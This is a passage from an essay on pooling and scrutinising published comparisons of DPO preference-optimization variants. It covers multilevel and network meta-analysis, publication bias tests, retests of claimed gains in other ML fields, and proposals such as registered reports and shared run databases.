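All the formulas above treat the six results as independent, although the results come from only two papers. A common check is to leave out one result at a time and recalculate. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026) describes this as a way to find out whether a pooled estimate depends heavily on a single study. Here it gives random-effects averages between 2.5 and 4.2 points, which is fairly reassuring. Leaving out one paper at a time is much less reassuring, because the four set-ups of Meng and colleagues average 5.0 points and the two of Gorbatovski and colleagues average −0.2, with an interval from −2.4 to 1.9.

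Nearly all the disagreement is between papers. Of the total Q of 16.3, differences within papers account for only 2.0, which is less than chance would usually produce. Set-ups in the same paper share researchers, code, a tuning procedure and a general approach to evaluation, so their results tend to be similar.

The standard remedy is a multilevel model. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, use one with three levels for classifiers that label the sentiment of tweets. They write the result of trial $i$ in study $j$ as

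$$y_{ij}=\mu+\xi_j+\zeta_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\xi_j$ is the study's own deviation from the overall mean, $\zeta_{ij}$ is the trial's deviation from the study's mean, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is sampling error. Results from the same study share $\xi_j$, so we learn more about that study from more results, but averaging them doesn't remove $\xi_j$.

For SimPO and DPO, the sample size is therefore closer to two than to six. The two papers' averages have a mean of 2.4 points and a standard error of 2.6. A normal approximation gives an interval from −2.8 to 7.6. With only two papers, however, the correct multiplier comes from the t-distribution and is 12.7 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval to −31 to 36. When two research groups disagree, their results are almost no help in predicting what a third would find, however many models each group trained.

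Treating every comparison as a separate study gives more influence to papers that report more comparisons. The SimPO paper has two further comparisons, with leads of 5.5 points on relabelled Llama-3-Instruct data and 4.6 points on Gemma-2-9B. Including both as separate studies would raise the ordinary random-effects average from 3.2 to 3.6 and narrow its interval to 1.7 to 5.6, even though they add no results from another research group.

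Robust variance estimation handles dependence differently. It keeps the usual weights but calculates the standard error from each paper's total weighted deviation from the average:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sum_j\big(\sum_i w_{ij}(y_{ij}-\hat\mu)\big)^2}{\big(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big)^2}$$

This method doesn't require knowing how strongly the results within a paper are correlated, which papers almost never report, but it needs many papers. Weighted deviations always sum to zero, so with only two papers, the two papers' totals are the same number with opposite signs. The formula then gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is somewhat above the ordinary model's 1.2 but still far too small. Corrections for small numbers of papers exist, but they can't make up for the information missing when there are only two.

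### Shared baselines, questions and judges

Results within one set-up are also dependent when several variants share a DPO run as their baseline. The covariance between two variants' leads over DPO equals the variance of the shared DPO score, so the leads have a correlation of one half if all scores are equally uncertain.

Suppose someone wanted to know whether alternatives to DPO beat it on average, and used the eight other methods that Meng and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their mean is 6.5 points below DPO. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Treating the eight differences as independent gives the mean a standard error of 0.7. The correct value is

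$$\sqrt{1.4^2+\frac{1.4^2}{8}}\approx 1.5$$

because the DPO score enters all eight differences and its error never averages out. If seeds add another 2 points of standard deviation, the correct value becomes 2.6. The fix is easy when the analyst knows which results share a run. The analyst puts the covariances into a matrix $V$ and replaces the simple weights with its inverse. Copied baselines make the same correction necessary across papers, but only a reader who traces where each score came from would know.

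Shared test questions also link results from different papers. All six SimPO comparisons use the same 805 AlpacaEval questions, so if those questions suit SimPO's style, all six leads are slightly too high. All six also use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which could bias them in the same way. In principle, a model could include an effect for each benchmark and each judge, just as the three-level model has an effect for each study, but estimating these effects requires results from several benchmarks and several judges. When every comparison uses the same benchmark or judge, its effect can't be separated from the method's advantage.

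### Comparing variants through DPO

Few papers compare any given pair of variants, but almost all include DPO. Network meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to compare drugs that were each tested only against a placebo, exploits such a common comparator. If $d_{AD}$ is method A's lead over DPO and $d_{BD}$ is method B's, the indirect comparison is

$$\hat d_{AB}=\hat d_{AD}-\hat d_{BD},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat d_{AB})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat d_{AD})+\mathrm{Var}(\hat d_{BD})$$

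An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one of the same size because it combines the errors of four scores instead of two, and the variances of those errors add.

SimPO and IPO can be used to test indirect comparison, because two papers compared them both with each other and with DPO. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on Llama-3-8B (Base) in Meng and colleagues, and IPO beat DPO by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B in Gorbatovski and colleagues. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an indirect estimate that SimPO beats IPO by 2.4 points, with a standard error of 2.4. Using the SimPO–DPO difference from the second paper and the IPO–DPO difference from the first gives 4.6 points instead. In the direct comparisons, SimPO beat IPO by 7.6 points in the first paper and trailed it by 0.5 in the second. The gap between these two direct results is 3.3 times its standard error, so test-set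 noise is unlikely to be the cause.

Network meta-analysis assumes that the studies are exchangeable. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* states the underlying idea for ordinary random-effects models: the size of a study's deviation must not depend on which study it is. Before looking at the results, an analyst should have no reason to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. In a network, this must also hold across comparisons, so the studies of A against DPO must resemble the studies of B against DPO in everything that affects the size of the gain.

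This assumption fails when papers tune the same method differently. In a drug trial, 20 milligrams of a compound is the same treatment in every hospital, but IPO is a formula with adjustable settings, and these differed between the two papers. The lowest value of its main setting in the SimPO paper was 0.01, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best result at 0.001. The settings for DPO also differed, as described earlier. The network therefore links two different versions of IPO through two different versions of DPO.

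The problem is worse when each paper favours its own method. Suppose that methods A and B are exactly as good as DPO, but each paper tunes its new method more carefully, which adds 3 points to that method's score. The first paper introduces A and finds it 3 points above DPO. The second introduces B, uses A as a baseline, and finds B 3 points above both A and DPO. If all the scores are equally precise, a network meta-analysis puts A 1.5 points above DPO and B 3.75 points above DPO, so it ranks three equally good methods from newest to oldest. A's lead shrinks because the second paper tested A without the extra tuning. B's lead grows beyond 3 points because B also beat A by 3 points, and the analysis estimates that A is better than DPO.

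A network of comparisons can reveal such inconsistency if it has closed loops of at least three methods linked by comparisons from different papers. Direct and indirect estimates of the same difference will then disagree. If each variant appears only in the paper that introduced it and only against DPO, the network is a star with DPO in the middle. It has no loops, so it can't reveal inconsistency even if its estimates are wrong.

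### Explaining the differences

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity by predicting effect sizes from features of the studies, such as model size or the number of settings tried. It is the obvious response to unequal tuning. The analyst assumes that studies are exchangeable after adjusting for these features, rather than exchangeable without adjustment.

In the SimPO example, a single variable indicating which paper a result came from explains all the estimated heterogeneity. But that variable captures every difference between the two groups, including their stake in SimPO, their tuning grids and their Llama versions. The regression can't separate the effects of these differences because they all change together. To estimate the effect of the tuning grid, we would need papers in which inventors used equal grids and papers in which others used unequal ones.

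Small samples also make the results unstable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared how well language models and humans persuade people, and tested whether the model family, the form of conversation and the topic affected the results. None had a significant effect alone, but together they explained 82% of the between-study variance. Combining them also reversed a result. GPT-3 models had been slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models, but in the combined regression they were significantly more persuasive. That regression had six coefficients for only 12 effect sizes. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, and the reversal is better evidence of overfitting than of GPT-3 models being more persuasive.

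### What others have managed to pool

Earlier meta-analyses of AI research have had varying success. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

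These averages need only the two scores from each comparison, which nearly every paper reports. Sprague and colleagues also averaged the results within each paper and category before looking at trends, so that papers with dozens of comparisons wouldn't dominate. The method works here because the differences between types of task are large. A few points of noise or bias would not hide a 12-point gain on mathematics, but they could easily produce all of a typical gain over DPO. Sprague and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. This agreement makes the conclusion much more convincing than the meta-analysis or the experiments would alone, because the experiments weren't affected by the choices made in the 110 papers.

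Rohde and colleagues used formal weights. They pooled 195 accuracies from 20 studies of sentiment classifiers. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so its sampling error follows from the number of test items, and a standard transformation makes the variance depend on that number alone:

$$v=\frac{1}{4n+2}$$

For the 1,319 questions of GSM8K at a score near 50%, this formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as the simpler formula used earlier. An analyst can use it to calculate the evaluation noise of any right-or-wrong benchmark even if a paper doesn't report it, but it doesn't account for variation between seeds.

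Rohde and colleagues found an average accuracy of 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%, but Q was 518,042, when sampling error alone would produce about 194. Differences between studies made up about 71% of the variation and differences within studies 29%. The published variances imply a prediction interval of roughly 46% to 99% for a new classifier, so the average is of little use for prediction. Twelve study features together explained only a third of the variance between studies. One reason for the spread is that the meta-analysis pooled absolute scores, which depend on how hard each dataset is and how many classes it has. Pooling the difference between two classifiers tested on the same data would have removed much of this variation. This is a good reason to pool gains over DPO and never the win rates themselves.

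In the persuasion study, Hölbling and colleagues began with 112 distinct records and ended with seven studies, which had 17,422 participants and gave 12 effect sizes. None of the seven reported a standardized effect, so the researchers calculated Hedges' g from means, standard deviations and test statistics. They dropped four other papers that lacked the necessary numbers, after writing to ask for them and not getting enough information. The pooled difference between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09 and an $I^2$ of 76%. If the 12 estimates were equally precise, the prediction interval would be about −0.2 to 0.3, so either language models or humans could have a modest advantage in a particular setting even if there is no difference on average.

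Software can now do much of this work. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated system that repeated the persuasion meta-analysis and reached a similar pooled estimate. The system found an $I^2$ of 88%, and only seven of its effect sizes could be matched with those in the original. Such systems reduce the work of finding papers and extracting numbers, and would suit a literature with dozens of DPO variants, but they can't extract standard deviations that were never published.

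Two other studies avoided that problem by working with detailed results instead of published summaries. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) applies random-effects models to 126 configurations of AI coding agents, treating each configuration as a study. It then uses meta-regression to test whether the agent framework or the underlying language model explains the differences. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) compares methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Its statistical model has terms for the learning method, the strategy used to select the final model, and their interaction, plus a random effect for each dataset.

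That last design comes closest to what the DPO literature needs. Its interaction term would show whether one method gains more than another from a particular way of choosing settings, a difference that unequal tuning hides. Fitting it requires results for every method under every selection strategy. Tables of best scores don't contain these results, but a research group that has kept the scores from its whole grid could supply them.

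### Which tools carry over

Much of the toolkit can be used on DPO variants now, while other parts depend on information that papers usually omit.

| Tool | What it requires | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of gains | Scores for both methods, number of test questions | Usually in the paper |
| Exact error of a gain | Verdicts on each question for both methods | Seldom published |
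| Separating seeds from set-ups | Repeated training runs | Rare for chat benchmarks |
| Multilevel or robust models | Many research groups testing the same pair of methods | Perhaps for SimPO and DPO, not for most variants |
| Meta-regression on tuning | Full grids and budgets for every method | Sometimes in an appendix |
| Network meta-analysis | Comparable tuning of every method in every paper | Largely missing |

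Baltes and Ralph add two requirements for any meta-analysis. Researchers should try hard to find all relevant studies, including unpublished ones. They should also assess each study's quality, then either exclude weak studies or include quality in the statistical model. For DPO variants, assessing quality would mostly mean asking the questions from earlier sections, such as whether the baseline received its own search and whether the study's researchers trained the baseline or copied its score.

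Even complete reporting wouldn't remove errors that the papers share, and the usual checks can't detect them. Suppose that every comparison of SimPO and DPO overstates SimPO's lead by 2 points. Subtracting 2 from all six leads lowers the random-effects average from 3.2 to 1.2 points and moves the interval from 0.8 to 5.7 down to −1.2 to 3.7, so the advantage is no longer statistically clear. But Q, $I^2$, $\hat\tau$ and the amount by which the average changes when any one comparison is left out all stay the same, because they depend on the differences between results, and a bias that is equal in every result doesn't change those differences.

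An analyst who knows the likely size of a bias can correct for it by subtracting the expected bias from the estimate and adding the variance of the bias to the variance of the estimate. If the analyst expected a bias of 3 points in the four original SimPO set-ups, with a standard deviation of 2, the average of 5.0 would become 2.0 with a standard error of 2.2. The estimate of the bias has to come from other evidence, such as an experiment that gives both methods the same search or has people judge the same answers.

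## Unreported results, retests and shared protocols

A meta-analysis can combine only the results that researchers report. When a new variant fails to beat DPO, its inventors have little reason to write a paper about it, so the published variants are a selection from all those that people tried. Picking the best of many settings within one paper inflates gains in a similar way, but readers can at least look for the other settings in the appendix, whereas they have no way to look up a variant that was abandoned without being published.

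### When only the winners appear

Suppose that many research groups each invent a variant that is exactly as good as DPO. Each group compares one run of each method on AlpacaEval 2, where the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. If a group writes a paper only when its variant leads by more than 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, one variant in 40 leads to a paper. The average lead in those papers is

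$$\mu+s\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)},\qquad c=\frac{3.9-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the true gain, $s$ is the standard error, $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(c)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw lies below $c$. With a true gain of zero, this gives 2 × 2.34, or 4.7 points.

| True gain | Variants that lead to a paper | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 7% | 4.8 |
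| 3 | 32% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 71% | 6.0 |

When the true gain rises from zero to 1 point, the average published gain hardly changes, but the number of unreported failures for each published paper falls from about 39 to 13.

The rule in this example is strict. If groups wrote up every lead, however small, the average published gain would be 1.6 points. However, most groups don't know how much their scores vary between seeds. If seeds add 2 points of standard deviation to each score, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. A group that accounts only for variation from the test questions still treats a lead of 3.9 points as a clear win, so one in eight worthless variants passes, with an average lead of 5.7 points.

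Selective reporting is a poor explanation for SimPO's results, since SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in four different set-ups. It is a better explanation when a paper reports a single narrow win with one model and one seed. Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned DPO variants, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. Most inventors report that their variant beats DPO, yet most of the older variants scored below DPO in the SimPO paper. Unreported failures could explain this, but so could inventors tuning their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

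### Looking for the missing papers

Medical researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies cluster near the average and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with weak results stay in the drawer, one side of the wide end is empty. Egger's test checks for this with a weighted regression:

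$$y_i=a+b\,\mathrm{SE}_i+\text{error}$$

Without selection, $b$ should be close to zero. In the example where no variant is better than DPO and only clear wins are published, the average published gain is 2.34 standard errors, so $b$ would be about 2.3 and $a$ about zero.

Egger's test works only if some studies are much more precise than others, which is common in research on people. In the meta-analysis of persuasion by Hölbling and colleagues, the test gave a p-value of 0.018, and *AutoSynthesis* reports 0.006 for its automated version of that meta-analysis. But AlpacaEval always has 805 questions, so comparisons that use it tend to have similar precision. The six comparisons of SimPO and DPO in the previous section have standard errors between 1.4 and 2.0 points, and Egger's regression gives them a slope of 6.8 with a 95% interval from about −9 to 23. The fitted line implies that SimPO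 would trail DPO by 8 points in an infinitely large study, which is not credible.

On a fixed test, the standard error also depends on the score. It is larger for a win rate near 50% than for one near 10%, so a method that greatly improves a weak model also raises the standard error. The funnel plot can then be lopsided even if no papers are missing.

A p-curve, which is a histogram of only the significant p-values, doesn't require studies of different sizes. If the true effect is zero, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so half lie below 0.025. With a true gain of 3 points and a standard error of 2, about 71% do. Distinguishing 71% from 50% takes about 33 papers, which might be possible for DPO variants if the p-values were right. They usually won't be, because papers rarely include seed variance when calculating them. In the example with seed noise, every variant is exactly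 as good as DPO, but 76% of the apparently significant p-values would lie below 0.025, so the p-curve would look like good evidence of real gains.

Selection models estimate the true effect and the chance of publication together. The analyst might assume that significant results are always published and that others are published with some unknown probability, then find the values that make the published results most likely. This requires a standard error for every result and a fair number of published results that are not significant. Without any of those, the estimate depends on how the published gains are distributed above the significance threshold. It would then take roughly 180 papers to distinguish a true gain of zero from a true gain of 1 point, because the average published gains in the two cases differ by only about 0.1 points.

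When a paper reports no standard errors, an analyst can estimate the part of the standard error that comes from the test questions, as described earlier. But the analyst can't estimate the part that comes from seeds using the paper alone, and all three tools depend on it.

### What survived in four other fields

Repeating the experiments is a more direct way to check how much of a published gain is real. Researchers have done this in several fields where, as with DPO, many papers claimed to improve on the same few baselines.

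Ad-hoc retrieval is the task of finding documents in a fixed collection that are relevant to a new query. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones but mostly over weak baselines, and the scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), a workshop paper on the same survey, counts 108 papers that used 83 different test collections, most of them subsets or combinations of 11 original ones. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one standard collection, higher than all but four of the results published on that collection since its release.

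Scores did rise on one web search task, so the survey could detect progress where it existed. Published scores are still an indirect measure, so Armstrong, Moffat and Webber also ran five public search systems in 17 configurations on nine collections. Using these runs as a common reference, they found no overall improvement in the median or the best entries to the annual evaluations that had produced the collections. Nine years after their study, Lin (2018) still described "cherry-picked points of comparison" as common in the field.

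Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are closer to DPO, because many of their variants differ mainly in the loss. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven versions the same architecture and tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four image datasets. They then retrained each version 50 times at its best setting, using new seeds. The table gives the average Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The original in the table is the "non-saturating" version from the first GAN paper.

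| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues report no evidence that any method consistently beats the original GAN. That is right for four of the five newer methods, each of which loses to the original on at least one dataset. It seems too strong for WGAN, which ties on MNIST and wins on the other three datasets by margins far larger than the error of a 50-run average. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* cites the GAN study as a parallel to its own null result for DPO variants. The studies are also alike in that their detailed results contain differences that their headline conclusions leave out.

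Lucic and colleagues also found that the best-performing method can depend on how many hyperparameter settings researchers try for each one. Dodge and colleagues later found the same for text classifiers.

Metric learning may be the closest match. It trains a network to place similar images near each other, usually with a loss on pairs or triplets of images and often with a margin. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 losses, one of them both with and without a method for choosing pairs. They tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds on data separate from the test set, then trained it 10 times at the best setting. Many papers had claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. The next table shows the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right class.

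| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best newer method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 67.7 | −0.4 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 85.5 | +3.7 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 76.2 | +3.1 |

The gains on cars and products are larger than the variation between runs, so some progress was real, but they are under 5% in relative terms. Musgrave and colleagues traced many of the inflated claims to low baseline scores that later papers kept citing. Those scores seem to come from one 2016 paper, whose code used only a small part of each batch and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Other papers started the new method from a stronger network than its rivals, or chose settings on the test set.

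The most recent retests concern optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates during pretraining. Inventors of new optimizers typically claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about 0.5 billion, they tuned every optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating the process until nothing improved. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Several earlier papers had used an AdamW recipe that became up to twice as fast when Wen and colleagues changed only its learning rate.

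In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for a similar comparison and ranked AdEMAMix and MARS highest for their largest ordinary model, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP beat MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since averaging out noisy gradients helps most when batches are small. The two groups also searched different learning rates. A careful retest can therefore settle whether a baseline was weak without settling how the leading methods rank.

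How much of a claimed gain holds up in a retest depends on the field. Retrieval methods showed almost no cumulative gain, and metric learning kept perhaps a twentieth of the largest claims. The largest claimed training speedup was twofold, which would save half of the training tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, the retested speedup was 1.1-fold, which saves 9%, or about a fifth of the claimed saving. SimPO's average lead over DPO disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the two. But retests are also subject to selection, because researchers retest fields they already distrust, and a paper that finds every claim correct attracts less attention than one that finds most of them inflated.

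### Deciding to publish before seeing the result

Registered reports prevent journals from selecting studies by their results. Researchers submit their question and methods before running the experiment, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Part of that gap may be because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications.

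A plan for testing a DPO variant against DPO would name the starting model, the preference pairs, the judge, the settings to try for both methods, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that would matter, which would make a tie publishable.

Psychologists also run the same experiment in many laboratories. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, dozens of groups tested 28 earlier findings with shared materials, and about half held up. This design suits preference optimization because its results seem to differ more between research groups than within them. Suppose that the true difference between SimPO and DPO varies between groups with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that each comparison has a standard error of 2 points. If one group runs ten comparisons, the average has a standard error of

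$$\sqrt{2.5^2+\frac{2^2}{10}}=2.6$$

points. If ten groups run one comparison each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5^2+2^2}{10}}=1.0$$

for the same amount of training.

In the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, participants choose a recent conference paper and try to reproduce its results. This catches broken code and lucky runs, but not an unfair baseline if participants copy the original settings. A faithful repeat of the SimPO experiments, for example, would again try no beta below 0.01 for DPO.

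Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques. This would reward people for finding weak baselines in published work. It would do little to get results reported for variants that failed and were never published. Researchers need a way to report those that takes less effort than writing a paper.

### Publishing every run

Researchers could share their runs in a public database. Armstrong and colleagues built one for information retrieval, evaluatIR.org, so that reviewers could compare a new result with every earlier one on the same test collection. They foresaw that the main obstacle would be the risk of rejection after an honest comparison, because few new methods were competitive with established systems.

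Wen and colleagues released the logs of their training runs along with the best settings and the effect of changing each one. Such records make disagreements easier to resolve, since nobody could have traced the different optimizer rankings to batch sizes and learning rates from a table of best scores alone. For DPO variants, a record of every run would let an analyst calculate seed variance, compare methods at equal tuning budgets and see the failures that such a table leaves out.

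*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* offers its framework as a shared benchmark for training algorithms. Someone adding an algorithm writes only the loss function, and the framework supplies the data, training code, evaluation and statistical tests. The paper also lists all raw evaluation outputs as released, which could help explain the puzzling standard deviations in its main table. A shared framework can also spread errors across methods. In this project, a single mistake in how the framework handled seeds affected many methods at once. A shared default setting can be just as harmful, as SimPO's score at a beta of 0.1 suggests.

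Standardizing how researchers choose and report settings is therefore safer than standardizing the settings themselves. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that optimizer papers report the range of settings searched, the tuning budget, the rule for picking the winner and whether the baselines received comparable tuning. It also recommends that researchers test several model sizes or state plainly that they tested only small ones. Most of this would carry over to DPO variants. A version for preference optimization should also set a minimum number of seeds and require papers to report the exact version of the judge model.

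### What a retest costs

| Study | Subject | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | DPO variants and other methods | 235 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Eight preference losses | 15,600 |
| Semenov and colleagues | Pretraining optimizers | 30,000 |
| Lucic and colleagues | GANs | 60,000 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues | DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO | 86,000 |

The GPU-hours aren't strictly comparable, because the GPUs range from a 2016 model to much faster recent ones. The studies that used the fewest and the most GPU-hours trained similar numbers of models. The study with the fewest made about 240 runs at roughly one GPU-hour each. The study with the most, by Ahrabian and colleagues, has grids containing 280 combinations, at about 300 GPU-hours each, including the time spent generating and scoring answers. Model size accounts for much of the difference.

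A focused retest is much cheaper than a survey of a whole field. By the calculation given earlier, detecting a 2-point difference takes 28 runs per method if the seed standard deviation is 2.27 points. Comparing one variant with DPO would therefore take 56 runs, or 56 to 112 GPU-days for 8-billion-parameter models at one to two GPU-days per run. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $4,000 to $8,000, assuming good settings for both methods are already known.

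### Automated synthesis and automated papers

Language models now do some of the work of combining studies. In *Empowering Meta-Analysis* (2024), Ahad, Sultan and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to write a meta-analysis's abstract from the abstracts of the studies it covers. Human readers judged 87.6% of the generated abstracts relevant, but the models did not calculate effect sizes.

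*AutoSynthesis*, from 2026, does the calculations. When it repeated the persuasion meta-analysis, it found 28 records, classified 19 as eligible and took effect sizes from eight. These included five of the seven studies in the human version. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't download the other. It also included a study of people's preferences between messages, which a lead researcher of the original meta-analysis considered irrelevant.

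The automated review's pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations, compared with 0.020 in the human version. The paper counts this as agreement because the gap is below 0.20, but that tolerance is larger than either estimate, and the two support different conclusions. The automated interval, from 0.06 to 0.23, indicates that language models persuade better than the comparison messages, while the human interval includes zero. Errors of this size would be serious for DPO variants, whose differences are also small. The system is still useful for producing a fast first draft, because a systematic review by hand often takes more than a thousand hours. It also keeps a record of each decision for people to check.

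The same paper lists automated reproducibility checks among the current uses of language models. DPO experiments suit such checks well, since the code is usually public, training takes hours and the result is a number. An agent could also look for copied results by searching many papers for baseline scores that match to the last digit. When rerunning experiments, it would still need instructions to tune the baseline, because otherwise it would reproduce unfair comparisons faster than people do.

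Automation also makes selecting favorable results cheaper. If no variant has a real advantage, it takes an average of 40 attempts to get one clear win by chance. Runs in the small-model study took 14 to 27 minutes each, so 40 runs would take at most 18 GPU-hours, or about $54. An agent that tries variants until one succeeds can produce a publishable result over a weekend, and its operator may not know how many failed.

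arXiv, the preprint server where machine learning researchers usually post their work first, has already had to respond to the rising number of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice the 20,569 of September 2024, and attributes part of the growth to AI tools. On October 1, arXiv introduced a stopgap limit of two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time for every submitter, and rejected papers count (Avasthi, 2026). The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

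The cap could make publication bias slightly worse. A researcher with three finished experiments and room for only two papers will probably leave out the experiment that failed. Reporting several failed variants in one paper would avoid this, and so would a database of runs, which has no such limit.

### The case for quick, cheap papers

Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, when AI tools can cut the time needed to answer a question from months to days. Since 2025, arXiv has also required review articles to pass peer review elsewhere before they are posted. If that rule covers meta-analyses, a meta-analysis of DPO variants could reach readers months after the papers it evaluates.

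Registered reports have a similar drawback. They cause delay, and their plans are limited by what researchers know when they write them. A registered comparison designed in May 2023, when DPO was new, would probably have used learning rates that were too high, and might have led people to abandon a good method.

Small studies of new optimizers have also produced real advances. Most of the claimed speedups over AdamW shrank on retesting, but even a 1.1-fold speedup is valuable when pretraining costs millions of dollars. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a version of Muon, one of the new optimizers. If every new optimizer had needed a large multi-laboratory study before publication, fewer people would have tried to develop one.

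Exploration and strict testing can be separate stages. Suppose a group has 20 new variants. Testing DPO and every variant with 28 seeds each takes 588 runs. Running each method once, then giving DPO and the three best variants 28 new runs each, takes 133. If one variant is truly 4 points better than the other 19, which are equal, it reaches the second stage about 75% of the time. With a 2-point advantage, it does so only about 40% of the time, so the single-run first stage would miss many of the small gains that most DPO papers report.
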